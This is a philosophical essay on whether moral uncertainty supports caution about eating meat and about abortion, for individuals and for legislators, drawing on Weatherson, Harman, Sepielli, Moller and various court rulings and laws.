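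A sentientist can ignore a five-day embryo but not a large organoid that might feel pain. Someone moved by the Deprivation Argument may instead worry about the embryo and ignore the organoid, because the embryo could have a future like ours and the organoid has none. A chimeric pig, which carries some human cells, should worry anyone already worried about ordinary pigs, since it is at least as likely to matter morally. Someone who would forbid killing a chimeric pig for a transplant that could save a life can hardly allow killing an ordinary pig for food, unless they think the human cells greatly raise the chimeric pig's moral status.

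### Who has to be cautious about embryos

Guerrero's principle applies to a scientist who knows that she does not know whether embryos have significant moral status. She would be to blame for destroying them to test a cosmetic, but perhaps not for destroying them to study the causes of miscarriage, if she reasonably believed that something morally substantial compelled her. A couple could offer the same defense for creating embryos to have a child. They would find it harder to defend discarding the spare embryos while they can afford to store them, though some couples will have weighty reasons not to let strangers raise their genetic child.

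Matheson's principle gives a different result because it applies only when refraining is known to be permissible. Some experts think it would be gravely wrong for a country to abandon embryo research, so the principle may not require a government to stop it. But nobody thinks it is wrong for a particular scientist to study mice instead, or for a couple not to have IVF. If Matheson's experts are as divided over embryos as they are over animals, his full principle forbids the scientist and the couple to destroy embryos. His weaker version would exempt a couple for whom childlessness is a significant moral sacrifice, but probably not the scientist.

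For people who weigh probabilities, the answer depends on how small a chance they thought was enough to condemn eating meat. Someone who gave up pork over a 1 per cent chance that pigs matter, and who gives embryos a weight of 1/100, can't easily support research that destroys them. On the invented numbers above, each embryo would have to yield ten lives. But a person who gave up pork because they thought pigs very probably matter, and who gives an embryo a weight of one in a million, can support most serious research and IVF.

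A cautious position between these would avoid using embryos for trivial purposes, use models instead wherever they will do, and create fewer spare embryos in IVF. British law already restricts research to listed purposes and lets scientists create embryos for it only when surplus ones won't do. That may satisfy Guerrero, but Oddie's rule requires far more of anyone whose estimate is as high as 1/10.

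## The view that moral doubt should not guide action

Guerrero, Matheson and Oddie disagree about how cautious a person should be about killing a pig or an embryo, but they all assume that her moral doubts can count against doing so. Weatherson rejects that assumption. If he is right, step 1 of the symmetry charge is false, and the argument from doubt fails for both meat and abortion.

### Carla, Martha and Agnes

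Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she thinks contains sweetener. Then she remembers that she kept arsenic in a similar bottle last week. She is fairly sure, but not certain, that she threw the arsenic out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak isn't wrong, though she has the doubts anyone might have about a philosophical conclusion. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She has also read the literature and is fairly sure that a fetus at this stage does not matter enough to make abortion wrong.

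Weatherson stipulates that all three women are right. The bottle contains sweetener, and in the story both eating meat and having an abortion are permissible. If any of them does wrong by going ahead, it can only be because she took a reckless chance. Each also has an alternative she knows is permissible. Carla can leave out the syrup, Martha can order the tofu and Agnes can continue the pregnancy.

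Weatherson thinks Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the syrup, but Martha and Agnes would do nothing wrong. Carla would be endangering people who she knows matter. Martha and Agnes know what they would be doing and what it would affect, and are unsure only whether it matters morally. He thinks what a person should do depends on what is actually valuable, not on her beliefs or evidence about it. He calls this normative externalism and admits that it isn't particularly intuitive.

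The argument with the missing premise, which he calls the "Might" argument, is meant to cover both Martha and Agnes:

1. Eating the steak, or having the abortion, might be wrong.
2. Eating vegetables, or continuing the pregnancy, is definitely permissible.
3. Missing premise.
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

### Why the simplest premise fails

The most obvious way to fill the gap is a principle that Weatherson calls ProbWrong: if one option might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. He argues that someone who is sure of this principle cannot remain merely unsure about meat. Suppose Martha is sure of ProbWrong, almost sure that she may eat meat, sure that she may eat vegetables, and aware that she has all these attitudes. She can then reason as follows:

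1. I am not certain that eating meat is permissible, so it might be wrong.
2. Eating vegetables is definitely permissible.
3. By ProbWrong, it is wrong for me to eat meat now.
4. I am sure of everything that led me to this conclusion, so I should be sure of the conclusion too.

Yet Martha was almost sure at first that eating meat was permissible. Even a doubt of 1 per cent would have turned into certainty that it is wrong. To be coherent, she must be completely certain either that eating meat is permissible, in which case ProbWrong does not apply, or that it is wrong. Weatherson finds this absurd, because the question is hard and a reasonable person can be unsure about it.

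The contradiction arises because ProbWrong uses "wrong" both for what Martha doubts and for the verdict on her. A defender of caution can avoid it by giving the word two meanings. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, distinguishes what a person objectively should do, which depends on which moral view is true, from what she subjectively should do, which depends on how probable the various views are. Martha can then be almost sure that eating steak is objectively permissible but certain that she subjectively should not eat it. Guerrero's principle also avoids the contradiction, because the doubt is about a pig's status and the verdict is about blame. Matheson's principle avoids it too, but leaves less room for doubt. Someone who accepts it can be unsure whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but she has to be sure that it is at least somewhat wrong.

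Weatherson expects such repairs. In Lockhart's version, choosing what might be wrong is irrational, but Weatherson doubts that Martha could be irrational for this reason without being at all immoral. He compares refuting the repairs one by one to a game of Whack-a-Mole, and argues instead that nobody should be looking for such a principle, because Martha's choice is not really like Carla's.

Sepielli rejects the "Might" argument too, although he defends caution. He thinks one has to know not only that an act might be wrong, but also how wrong it might be and what reasons there might be for doing it. Moller's five factors and the break-even credence account for both, so the failure of ProbWrong does not affect them.

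### An evening at the gallery

Weatherson compares Martha and Agnes with people whose choices affect mainly themselves. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and has the same doubts about his bottle as Carla has about hers, and it would plainly be irrational for him to use it. Bob's doubt is about what makes a life go well. A colleague has argued that welfare consists only of love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob is fairly sure that this is false, and in the story he is right. He can tell when a painting is beautiful, but he doesn't enjoy most art and has learned all he can from it. He could visit a gallery on his way home with almost no trouble, and the visit would do him good if his colleague were right, but he walks straight home. Bruce likes galleries but prefers playing video games with friends. He worries that the pleasure of art may be of a higher kind, but he plays the games anyway.

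Weatherson thinks Bob and Bruce are both rational. It is irrational to risk one's health, happiness or friendships for nothing, because in the story these are what welfare consists of. He denies that it is also irrational to risk anything that might, for all one knows, turn out to be part of welfare. His six cases fit together like this:

| | Doubt about facts | Doubt about what matters |
|---|---|---|
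| Risk to one's own welfare | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| Risk of acting wrongly | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

He groups Martha with Bob and Bruce because of the motive she would need to refuse the steak. Bruce would have to go to the gallery out of a desire for his life to go well, whatever that consists of. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she would have to refuse out of a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish. A good person who dives into a river to save a child does so because the child needs rescuing, not because rescuing people is right.

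The gallery example may be too mild to support this conclusion. On most theories of welfare, one visit would make little difference to Bob's life, so it is easy to agree that he needn't go. If he gave 10 per cent credence to a theory on which skipping the visit would ruin his life, walking past would look careless, even if the theory was false. People may also take risks with their own good that they may not take with someone else's, and if Martha is mistaken, the cow bears the loss.

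### Harman's argument from blame

Harman reaches a similar conclusion without relying on motives. Her target is uncertaintism, the view that a person's moral credences help determine how she should act. She argues against it in three steps:

1. If moral credences determine how people should act, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it.
2. People are not to blame when they act as they should given their whole state of mind, so this person would be blameless.
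3. People who act on false moral views are often to blame, so uncertaintism is false.

Harman's example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. He has thought about morality as much as most people do, and he believes his critics have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. She thinks Max is clearly to blame, because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

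Weatherson supports the contrast with two cases. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant that happens to have received bad supplies, and her spouse falls ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he thinks this is how parents should treat sons and daughters. When they discover their mistakes, only Hannibal has reason to be ashamed.

Harman calls her view actualism. She thinks that how people should act depends on the true morality and on their beliefs about non-moral facts, and that their moral doubts matter only as clues to those facts. In one example, Betsy must decide whether to press a red button without knowing what it does. An adviser whose sound moral views she shares tells her that pressing it is probably a minor duty but has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong. Betsy should leave the button alone, since the adviser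 evidently thinks it might kill or injure someone.

Other moral doubts contain no such information. Harman describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speeches have not changed his mind about any facts, such as how well women drive. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, uncertaintism implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks the father should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

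She also considers Bernard, a slaveholder who is 90 per cent sure that he has a duty to beat the people he enslaves but has begun to listen to abolitionists. He should obviously stop. A defender of caution would say this is because of his 10 per cent doubt, whereas Harman says it is because of what he knows he is doing to people he holds captive. She suspects that much of uncertaintism's appeal comes from cases like his. Caution looks wise in these cases because the doubt happens to be correct, but it looks much worse in Sue's case, where the doubt is mistaken.

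Harman extends her argument to Guerrero, Moller and Lockhart, arguing that all three are committed to excusing people like Max, whether or not they accept this. The charge doesn't fit Guerrero well, because his principle describes one way of deserving blame and does not imply that everyone else is innocent. It doesn't apply to Max, who has no doubts.

Sepielli offers a more general reply in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*. He bases what a person subjectively should do on how probable the moral views are, which may differ from how confident the person is. On this view, Max's certainty does not make it right for him to kill, and the father could teach Sue if the speeches gave no real support to the conservative view. But this reply brings Sepielli somewhat closer to Weatherson's position. According to a review of Weatherson's later book, *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson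 argues that his opponents either make everything depend on what a person happens to think or tell her to follow the principles that the evidence really supports, and the second option is already a form of externalism.

Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that ignorance of moral truths is arguably no excuse because, unlike some facts, they can in principle be found out. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, replies that a truth can be accessible in principle and still be out of reach for a serious person who has to decide now. He asks what more someone could do to avoid blame once she has tried as hard as she can to resolve her doubt. Harman would answer that she could spare the pig if pigs matter, but someone who cannot tell whether they matter cannot use that advice.

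### Caring about the cow

Sepielli denies that Martha must be a moral fetishist to refuse the steak. If she has a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters, the suffering itself can motivate her, though less than it would if she were certain. Similarly, people who drive to a shop that may be closed do so because they want groceries, not because they care whether the claim that it is open is true. Martha might say that she refused because eating the cow could turn out to be very wrong, but Sepielli thinks she would put it this way because mentioning only the cow's interests would suggest that she was sure they mattered. He points out that Smith himself holds that moral judgements motivate people more strongly when they are more confident in them. Sepielli sees nothing more fetishistic about being motivated by an uncertain judgement than by a certain one.

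This answers the charge as Weatherson first states it. In a note, Harman makes a separate objection that some apparently moral concern has no moral value because its object does not matter. If the cow's interests really don't matter in the way Martha fears, she is moved by something of no moral importance, like someone who goes out of her way to spare bricks. But this objection depends on the view that only the moral truth counts, so it gives no independent reason to accept that view.

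Martha might also be moved by the thought that killing the cow would be close to murder, or would seriously wrong the animal. Weatherson accepts that people can reasonably want to avoid the risk of specific faults such as cowardice or free-riding. He thinks these reasons are often weak, but he has no general objection to arguments of this type and grants that Guerrero's may work this way. Sepielli replies that the risk of doing something like murder is a reason of the same kind and is much harder to outweigh. Weatherson's concession therefore allows part of the argument from doubt, for abortion as well as for meat.

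Sepielli doubts that caution would be mistaken even if it did require an unattractive motive. We don't normally tell people to avoid an otherwise advisable act because they would do it for a bad reason. He adds that an uncertain person who ignores her doubt and simply picks an option is taking a leap of faith, and her motive for that is no better. Van de Poel agrees that some fetishism might be worth accepting in order to take moral uncertainty seriously.

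Yet van de Poel shares the worry behind the charge. He imagines a government that defends a lockdown by saying it has the highest expected choiceworthiness and inviting people to check the calculation. He objects that the government owes people the moral reasons for its decision, and the total doesn't show how reasons from different theories combine. He therefore rejects the calculation and proposes weighing moral uncertainty alongside other considerations until the decision-maker's judgements fit together. By the same standard, a person who gives up pork should be able to offer moral reasons concerning pigs, not just the result of a calculation.

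### Field's doctor and Moller's dean

In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field defends caution with Jackson cases, in which the sensible option is one the person knows is not the best. The original example is a physician choosing among three drugs. In Field's moral version, a doctor named Tanishka has a patient whose disorder makes a healthy leg feel alien, and he wants her to amputate it. Tanishka knows all the relevant facts but cannot decide whether respecting his choice matters more than avoiding harm. If it does, amputation is the best option and preventing it is terrible. If not, the reverse is true. She can also refer him for therapy, which will probably relieve some of his symptoms but not cure him.

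Field thinks Tanishka should choose therapy, just as the physician should choose the drug that only relieves the complaint. If moral doubt were irrelevant, Tanishka should choose whichever of the drastic options was in fact right. The example is persuasive, though some readers may favour therapy only because the patient can still have the operation later. That would be a good reason even for a doctor without moral doubts.

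Field also has to explain why many people think Martha may eat the steak. She thinks it is because only one meal is at stake, and because Martha is about 90 per cent sure and has studied the question carefully. Field then changes these details. In one version, Martha chooses between veganism and a lifetime of animal products. In another, Louise has read the same literature but is much less sure, and suspects that wishful thinking has influenced her. Nora is as confident as Martha, but only because eating meat seems natural to her and her neighbours see nothing wrong with it. Field thinks all three deserve more criticism than the original Martha. If moral doubt were irrelevant, these differences should not matter so much.

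Field compares Martha with Amber, who drives to an art gallery despite a small chance that she will kill someone on the way. We allow Amber to take this factual risk for a little pleasure, so we should not be surprised that we allow Martha her steak. But Amber's chance of killing someone is far below 10 per cent. If it were as high as Martha's chance of being wrong, nobody would excuse the trip. The comparison works only if eating one steak would be a minor wrong, so it does not help Agnes in the same way, because one abortion would be a grave wrong if Marquis is right. If factual and moral doubts count equally, Agnes has to rely on the burden of pregnancy or on having very little doubt.

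The case of Huckleberry Finn also challenges caution, because he deserves praise for helping Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. Field replies that Huck is reckless, but that we praise him for responding to Jim's humanity. She imagines a cousin, Tuck, who frees an enslaved person only to spite the owner and deserves no praise. Harman can explain this difference equally well, since Tuck does not care about the person he frees.

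Moller's example of Frank, the dean who ignored four committee members' objections to avoid some paperwork, is a more direct counterexample. Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to consult his institution's advisers whatever he thinks about moral risk. He adds that the four must either know some fact about the plan that Frank doesn't or hold a moral theory that he rejects. In the first case, Frank is taking a factual risk and should listen. To isolate the second case, Weatherson supposes that everyone agrees about the plan's effects and which moral tests it passes, and that the four object only because they are committed Kantians and the plan breaks Kant's categorical imperative. He thinks Frank can then ignore them.

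This is a good answer to Frank's case, but not to Moller's other example. Sally, who conceives a child now instead of waiting a month, knows all the relevant facts. Weatherson's view implies that she does nothing wrong if her reasoning happens to be correct, even though she thinks there is nearly an even chance that she is doing something terrible and could avoid it with almost no sacrifice.

### Advice for someone who cannot decide

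Sepielli's main argument for caution is that people who are unsure what is right need a rule they can follow. Weatherson replies that the supposedly helpful rules conflict with one another. He describes a woman who divides her credence among three moral views, which score her options like this, with any score of zero or more meaning that the option is permissible:

| Option | View X (50%) | View Y (10%) | View Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
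|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, but the ranking is the same.) Lockhart's original rule favours B, the option most likely to be permissible, while maximising expected value favours D. She could avoid whatever either rule ranks last, which leaves C, but then she would need a reason to trust this third rule. Eventually someone has to tell her which rule is correct, whether or not she believes it. Weatherson concludes that every theory imposes some standard that a sincere person might reject, so the standard may as well concern what actually matters.

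The regress is a real problem, and Sepielli says he has sketched a solution elsewhere. But the rules for acting under moral doubt often agree. Someone who is as unsure about pigs as Douglas is, and who would enjoy another dinner almost as much as pork, can spare the pig without first choosing between Lockhart's rule and expected value.

Sepielli also argues that moral doubt can be a reason to think further. Researchers who disagree about whether a dietary supplement is healthy should all keep studying it, including those who turn out to be right, and he thinks the same is true of hard moral questions. Weatherson accepts that moral reflection is worthwhile, but describes it as putting one's values in order rather than searching for the right as such. Sepielli objects that this does not explain why Martha's uncertainty gives her a reason to think further, since her belief is already true and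 she has no mistake to correct.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, treats moral doubt like any other doubt, but argues that people should weigh each option by how much they would want it if they supposed each moral theory in turn was true, rather than by how wrong it is on that theory. Suppose that Harry would get 1 point of pleasure from a pork chop and has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which eating it is a wrong of 1,000 points. Eating the chop scores −99 on the usual method. On Makins's method, the score depends on how much Harry would mind eating it overall if he supposed that the theory was true. If he would mind by only 5 points, it scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and he should eat it. If he would mind by 100 points, it scores −9.1, and he should not.

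This method prevents a theory with enormous stakes from automatically deciding the matter, and it doesn't require comparing the size of wrongs on different theories. It also gives Martha a motive that isn't fetishistic, since, supposing that cows matter, she may simply want the cow to live. But Makins is explaining how people can best pursue what they want. He allows that Harry, who is less concerned, may deserve moral criticism even though his choice is rational. The "Might" argument has to establish that Martha ought to refuse the steak even if she doesn't care much about cows, so this method cannot supply its missing premise.

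### What remains of the two arguments

On Weatherson's view, the symmetry charge fails, but only because the argument from doubt for vegetarianism fails too. Moral doubt had seemed to give people like Douglas a reason to spare pigs without having to answer the hard question. They lose that reason if moral doubt has no weight, which is one of the options Chappell considers.

This view still allows direct arguments that an act is wrong. Weatherson points out that someone can reject the "Might" argument and still think that killing animals or fetuses is wrong, just as someone can reject Pascal's Wager and still believe in God. A person could give up pork because she is convinced that pigs' suffering matters, and defend early abortion because she has considered Marquis's argument and rejected it. On this view, her remaining doubt about Marquis's argument would be no reason for caution. Many people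 want to hold both positions, but they would have to persuade others that pigs do matter, because showing that pigs might matter would not be enough.

The view is also less lenient than it sounds. If pigs matter, Martha does wrong by eating them, and Weatherson and Harman both deny that moral ignorance would excuse her, even if she had studied the question carefully. Weatherson also criticizes someone who believes that eating meat is wrong but does it anyway for the taste. Even if her belief is mistaken, he calls her a hypocrite and thinks she shows bad character. He denies that the same is true of someone who merely has some doubt, so his view treats a person quite differently once her suspicion becomes a belief.

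On this view, factual doubt can also still justify caution. An angler who is sure that pain matters but unsure whether fish feel it is in Carla's position, and so is a doctor who is unsure whether a fetus at 18 weeks can feel pain. Weatherson agrees that someone acts immorally by eating meat or having an abortion if she thinks that killing is wrong because it kills a being with a soul, and that there is a serious chance that cows or fetuses have souls. The Vatican's argument begins from doubt about when the soul arrives, so Weatherson's view does not answer it for people who share the Vatican's belief about why killing is wrong.

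## From a private choice to a law

A woman who continues a pregnancy because abortion might be wrong takes on the burden of her caution herself, but a legislator who votes to ban abortion for the same reason puts that burden on other women. People who make the symmetry charge, like Jensen's friend, often don't distinguish between the two decisions.

Wertheimer (1971), in *Understanding the Abortion Argument*, describes a Wagner enthusiast who has an abortion in her fourth month because she would otherwise give birth during the Bayreuth Festival. He thinks that hardly anyone would approve, but that one might still refuse to make the abortion a crime.

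### Who pays for a legislator's caution

Moller thinks the argument from risk works for individuals because nearly all the moral risk lies on one side, which is less clear for a legislator. If abortion is permissible, someone who bans it imposes enormous burdens on many women for no good reason, and Moller thinks this would be deeply wrong. He concludes that extending the argument to law isn't straightforward, though he doesn't claim that it can never support a ban.

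Weatherson extends the point to meat. A legislator who bans it seriously interferes with people's liberty, perhaps without sufficient reason. So even if caution were good advice for Martha when she chooses her dinner, it would not follow that the state should ban meat.

One can add this risk to the break-even formula. Let *p* now be the legislator's credence that an act is a grave wrong of size *W*. Let *C* be the burden of having to abstain, and *U* the additional wrong of imposing that burden on someone whose act was permissible. Allowing the act scores −*pW* and banning it scores −*C* − (1 − *p*)*U*, so a ban is better when

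*p* > (*C* + *U*)/(*W* + *U*).

In the earlier invented figures for pregnancy, *C* was 2,000 and *W* was 10,000. If *U* is 5,000, the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 7,000/15,000, or about 47 per cent. For a meal, *C* was 1 and *W* was 1,000. If *U* is again 2.5 times *C*, the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to 3.5/1,002.5, or about 0.35 per cent. On these figures, a legislator who is 30 per cent confident that each act is gravely wrong would have reason to avoid both herself, but to ban only the meal.

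Moller's point has much less effect if killing a fetus is 1,000 times as bad as the burden of pregnancy. The threshold for banning abortion is then also about 0.35 per cent, which almost any serious doubt exceeds.

### Victims who have not consented

The strongest answer to Moller is that laws exist to protect third parties. If a fetus or a pig may have full moral status, a state that leaves it unprotected also imposes a risk on it without its consent.

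Liberals often propose that Catholics follow their own beliefs about abortion and let everyone else do the same. Wertheimer explains that a Catholic who thinks the fetus is a human being cannot accept this truce, just as a liberal could not simply refrain from harming black people himself while leaving racists free to harm them. Opponents of factory farming have the same reason to be dissatisfied with the reply that nobody is making them eat bacon.

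Matthew Braddock develops this answer in *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal*. One of his examples is a driver who speeds through a red light at a blind intersection because she will lose her job if she misses her flight. She is guilty of reckless endangerment even if no car is coming. Braddock argues that abortion after ten weeks is similar because there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that the fetus is a person. He concludes that lawmakers should ban it if a ban would prevent more expected harm than it would cause.

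His evidence for the 1 in 5 figure includes the roughly even split among experts and the public, the fetus's resemblance to premature babies, and the way women usually grieve after a miscarriage. The resemblance is weak at ten weeks, when a fetus is only three or four centimetres long. The grief mostly follows wanted pregnancies. The split is better evidence, although it supports having some doubt more clearly than any particular number.

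The endangerment comparison has the same weakness as the demolition example, because the driver's doubt is purely factual. Braddock also describes a mother who considers killing her severely disabled child and is unsure whether it would be wrong, but that child is plainly a person. None of his opening examples involves doubt about whether a being known to be present has the moral status of a person. Existing recklessness laws therefore don't settle the question, though a legislator still has to decide which beings the law will protect.

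Deane-Peter Baker reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that a liberal state must be neutral between reasonable moral views. According to Brennan's review of *Citizen Killings*, Baker counts a view as reasonable if a significant part of the population holds it and respected thinkers defend it. In his view, when the state can't avoid taking sides, it should choose the policy with the least moral risk. Baker thinks wrongly permitting mass killing would be far worse than wrongly forcing women to bear children, so he would outlaw abortion. He adds that the state would have to care for the children or find them homes, and might have to support the women during pregnancy.

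The view that killing animals for food is gravely wrong has respected defenders, but it may not have enough supporters to count as reasonable in Baker's sense. A fetus would then get the benefit of the doubt denied to a pig, merely because fewer people worry about pigs. That is a poor basis for deciding which possible victims to protect, since slaves would have failed the same test wherever few free people objected to slavery.

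Baker also compares a ban on abortion with conscription. Many people think a state may force civilians to dig trenches or do aid work in an emergency, and he sees compulsory pregnancy as a similar demand. But states rarely demand the use of someone's body in this way, even to save a person whose moral status nobody doubts. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a Pennsylvania judge refused to make a man donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, although the judge called the refusal morally indefensible. The case is a reason to set *U* high, except for people who think abortion is killing rather than a refusal of aid, since they will reject the comparison.

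### A ban on abortion and a ban on factory farming

A ban does good only if it prevents the act. *Confronting State-Sanctioned Reproductive Abuse* (2026) cites estimates from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, that the number of abortions in the United States was stable overall. Fewer women travelled to other states, but many more got pills through telehealth from clinicians protected by their own states' laws. The bans may still have prevented some abortions, because the total might otherwise have risen. Braddock's proposed ban might also be easier to enforce, since women mostly use pills sent by post early in pregnancy.

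Suppose a ban prevents half the abortions that women seek, and that each woman who has one anyway bears a burden of 1,000 points from travel, delay or the risk of prosecution. For every two women who seek an abortion, the ban then imposes one burden of pregnancy and one of these smaller burdens, which protects no fetus. This adds 1,000 to the numerator, so the threshold rises from 47 per cent to 8,000/15,000, or about 53 per cent.

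Braddock would punish abortion providers but presume that women are exempt. He thinks women often act out of desperation or under pressure, and that prosecutors need their testimony. Harsh penalties might also turn the public against the law. The exemption would reduce the burden of a ban, but it may not keep pregnant women out of court. Haussler (2026) cites a finding that at least 210 pregnant people in the United States faced charges over conduct associated with pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth in the year after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the highest number recorded in a single year. The count covers much more than abortion, so it doesn't measure the effect of abortion bans, but it shows that a state can prosecute pregnant women under other laws.

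The state could take over some of the costs. Schouten (2017), in *Fetuses, Orphans, and a Famous Violinist*, argues that if fetuses have moral status, the whole society is obligated to care for unwanted ones, and pregnant women bear that obligation only derivatively. A legislator who bans abortion out of caution should therefore be willing to raise taxes for medical care, lost wages and childcare. This support would relieve much of the poverty that Londoño-Vélez and Saravia found among women in Colombia whom judges had denied an abortion.

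But nobody can share the pregnancy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* points out that adoption does not remove the rest of the burden either, because many women come to love the fetus during pregnancy and then cannot bear to give up the child. A ban makes some of them mothers when they did not want to be.

The burdens of banning factory farming are easier to spread. Shoppers would pay more for meat or eat less of it, which would be hardest on poor households, but a government could compensate them. Farmers and slaughterhouse workers would lose far more. Suppose that closing a farm that raises 500,000 chickens a year is a burden of 100,000 points to its owner. Counting only one year's birds, this adds 0.2 points per chicken, against a possible wrong of 1,000 points for each. A state can also offer to buy farmers out, as the Dutch government has done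 to reduce nitrogen pollution.

Such a ban could fail if shops replaced local meat with imports from factory farms abroad. Legislators could prevent much of this by banning the sale of the meat as well as its production. They could also ban the worst forms of confinement and leave people free to eat animals that lived better. This would answer much of Weatherson's worry about liberty without requiring anyone to settle whether killing a pig painlessly wrongs it.

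Both arguments from doubt are therefore weaker when used to justify a law rather than a private choice, and the argument about abortion is weakened more. Someone with serious moral doubts about factory farming can support a ban even after considering that it would be wrong to impose one needlessly. Whether equally serious doubts about abortion support a ban depends on how much worse killing the fetus would be than forcing a woman through pregnancy.

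### Disagreement and compromise

Many legislators have a settled view but know that reasonable people reject it. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, asks whether such legislators should compromise. He imagines Jane, a politician who wants abortion to be legal and publicly funded. The philosopher George Sher had suggested that someone like Jane, who must admit she could be mistaken, may have reason to give up the funding out of respect for her opponents.

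May, who calls such doubt "normatively inert", replies that the compromise is just as likely to be mistaken as Jane's own policy. She may still compromise to win votes or avoid dangerous conflict, but he calls those reasons pragmatic. The argument applies to the other side too. If abortion is as wrong as its opponents think, they have no principled reason to accept a law that permits it. Likewise, a legislator convinced that factory farming is a grave wrong would not have to settle for slightly larger cages just because farmers sincerely disagree.

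Moller quotes May as an example of someone who would ignore moral risk. But May counts "considerations of the various risks involved" among the reasons that can support a policy, so Jane can consider the chance that fetuses matter when she forms her view. May denies that Jane should then move towards her opponents because they still disagree.

Moller's notes cite two earlier discussions of abortion and doubt, by Raymond Pfeiffer and Arthur Kuflik. Kuflik argued in 1979 that people in a dispute have more to consider than the original issue, including peace and the value of hearing each other out. When they seek a compromise, each side acknowledges that the other's view is reasonable and insists on the same recognition for its own. May can accept that peace matters but would call it a pragmatic reason.

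*What does morality require when we disagree?* also argues, in reply to May, that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we think are wrong, so disagreement must be able to change what is right all things considered. If voting can do this, compromise might too. This argument shows that Jane should respect a law she voted against, but it's less clear that she should have voted for it.

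Véronique Zanetti describes first-trimester abortion in Germany as "illegal though punishment-exempt", and defends such legal compromises as serving social peace. Waligore, discussing Zanetti's view, objects that some parties may have no reason to want peace on those terms. Disputes about moral status raise a further difficulty, because voters who compromise over fetuses or pigs may each get something they want, but the beings whose lives are at stake have no part in the agreement.

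### How laws treat the doubt

American courts first used doubt about the fetus to protect abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to decide when life begins, because experts in medicine, philosophy and theology could not agree. It held that Texas could not override a woman's rights by adopting one theory of life. Ziegler (2018) traces this use of uncertainty to the abortion-rights movement and argues that courts should separate scientific doubts from moral ones.

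Wertheimer gave a philosophical version of the argument two years before *Roe*. He argued that a state must be able to justify its coercion to its citizens. He thought the abortion laws of the time did so much damage that only protecting human lives could justify them, so the state had to demonstrate that a fetus is a human being. Since nobody could demonstrate this, he concluded that the laws were illegitimate. He stressed that this would not show that abortion was morally acceptable, or that a citizen who supported the laws deserved blame.

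This reverses the caution principle, because doubt now counts against the ban. Wertheimer requires proof only because the ban imposes such a heavy burden, and he allows that milder laws might not need it. Requiring proof for every law seems too strong, since the state would then fail to protect any victim whose status people disputed. He notes that the law already protects animals for their own sake, though we don't think they are human beings. By this standard, a state could restrict factory farming on weaker evidence than it would need to ban abortion.

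When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it took no position on when a fetus acquires rights and left abortion policy to elected representatives. Some abortion laws appeal to probability. *The Unethical Texas Heartbeat Law* interprets the 2021 Texas ban as based on the claim that a heartbeat makes personhood more probable, and objects that a better chance of being born alive does not change a fetus's moral status. But Texas legislators wrote only that a heartbeat predicts live birth, so the law does not rest on the argument from moral doubt.

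Georgia's legislators claimed certainty in their 2019 act, which includes unborn children in the legal definition of a natural person and declares that modern medical science has shown them to be "living, distinct persons". Science can show that a fetus is living and genetically distinct, but not that it has the moral status of a person.

The Alabama Supreme Court gave embryos outside the womb a similar protection in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024). A hospital patient had wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room and dropped several frozen embryos, and the parents sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a minor. The court held that "child" in that law covers embryos wherever they are. It added that if the word had been unclear, the state constitution's policy of protecting unborn life would have required the same reading. This rule resolves doubt in the embryo's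 favour, but the doubt is about what a statute means, and the court said it had none. Within three weeks, Alabama's legislature gave IVF providers immunity from claims over the death of embryos, but it did not change the court's reading of "child".

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 is much less demanding, and does not forbid people to boil lobsters. It covers all vertebrates except humans, along with decapods and cephalopods such as octopuses, and ministers can add other invertebrates. A committee reports on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways its policies might harm these animals as sentient beings, and a minister must respond to Parliament within three months.

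Doubt influenced the Act but was not its stated justification. The government added crabs and octopuses after a scientific review led by Birch, who had argued for precaution where the evidence of sentience is incomplete. But Lord Goldsmith, the minister who announced the change, said the science was now clear. The Act was probably easier to pass than a ban on a common farming practice because it imposed few burdens.

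A 2010 European Union directive on animal experiments comes closer to stating doubt as its reason. It protects mammal fetuses in the last third of their development, on the ground that they are "at an increased risk" of experiencing pain. Laboratories must treat them with some of the care they owe to animals already born. The directive does not cover human fetuses or require anyone to continue an unwanted pregnancy.

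## What the parallel means for people who design AI systems

A law applies in one country, but a company's instructions to an AI system can influence conversations worldwide. Some of those instructions concern whose interests count. In Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, an animal advocate considers teaching AI systems to apply compassion and fairness to everything capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of. A developer unsure which beings those are might choose precautionary inclusion, which means giving a being some moral consideration because it might have moral status.

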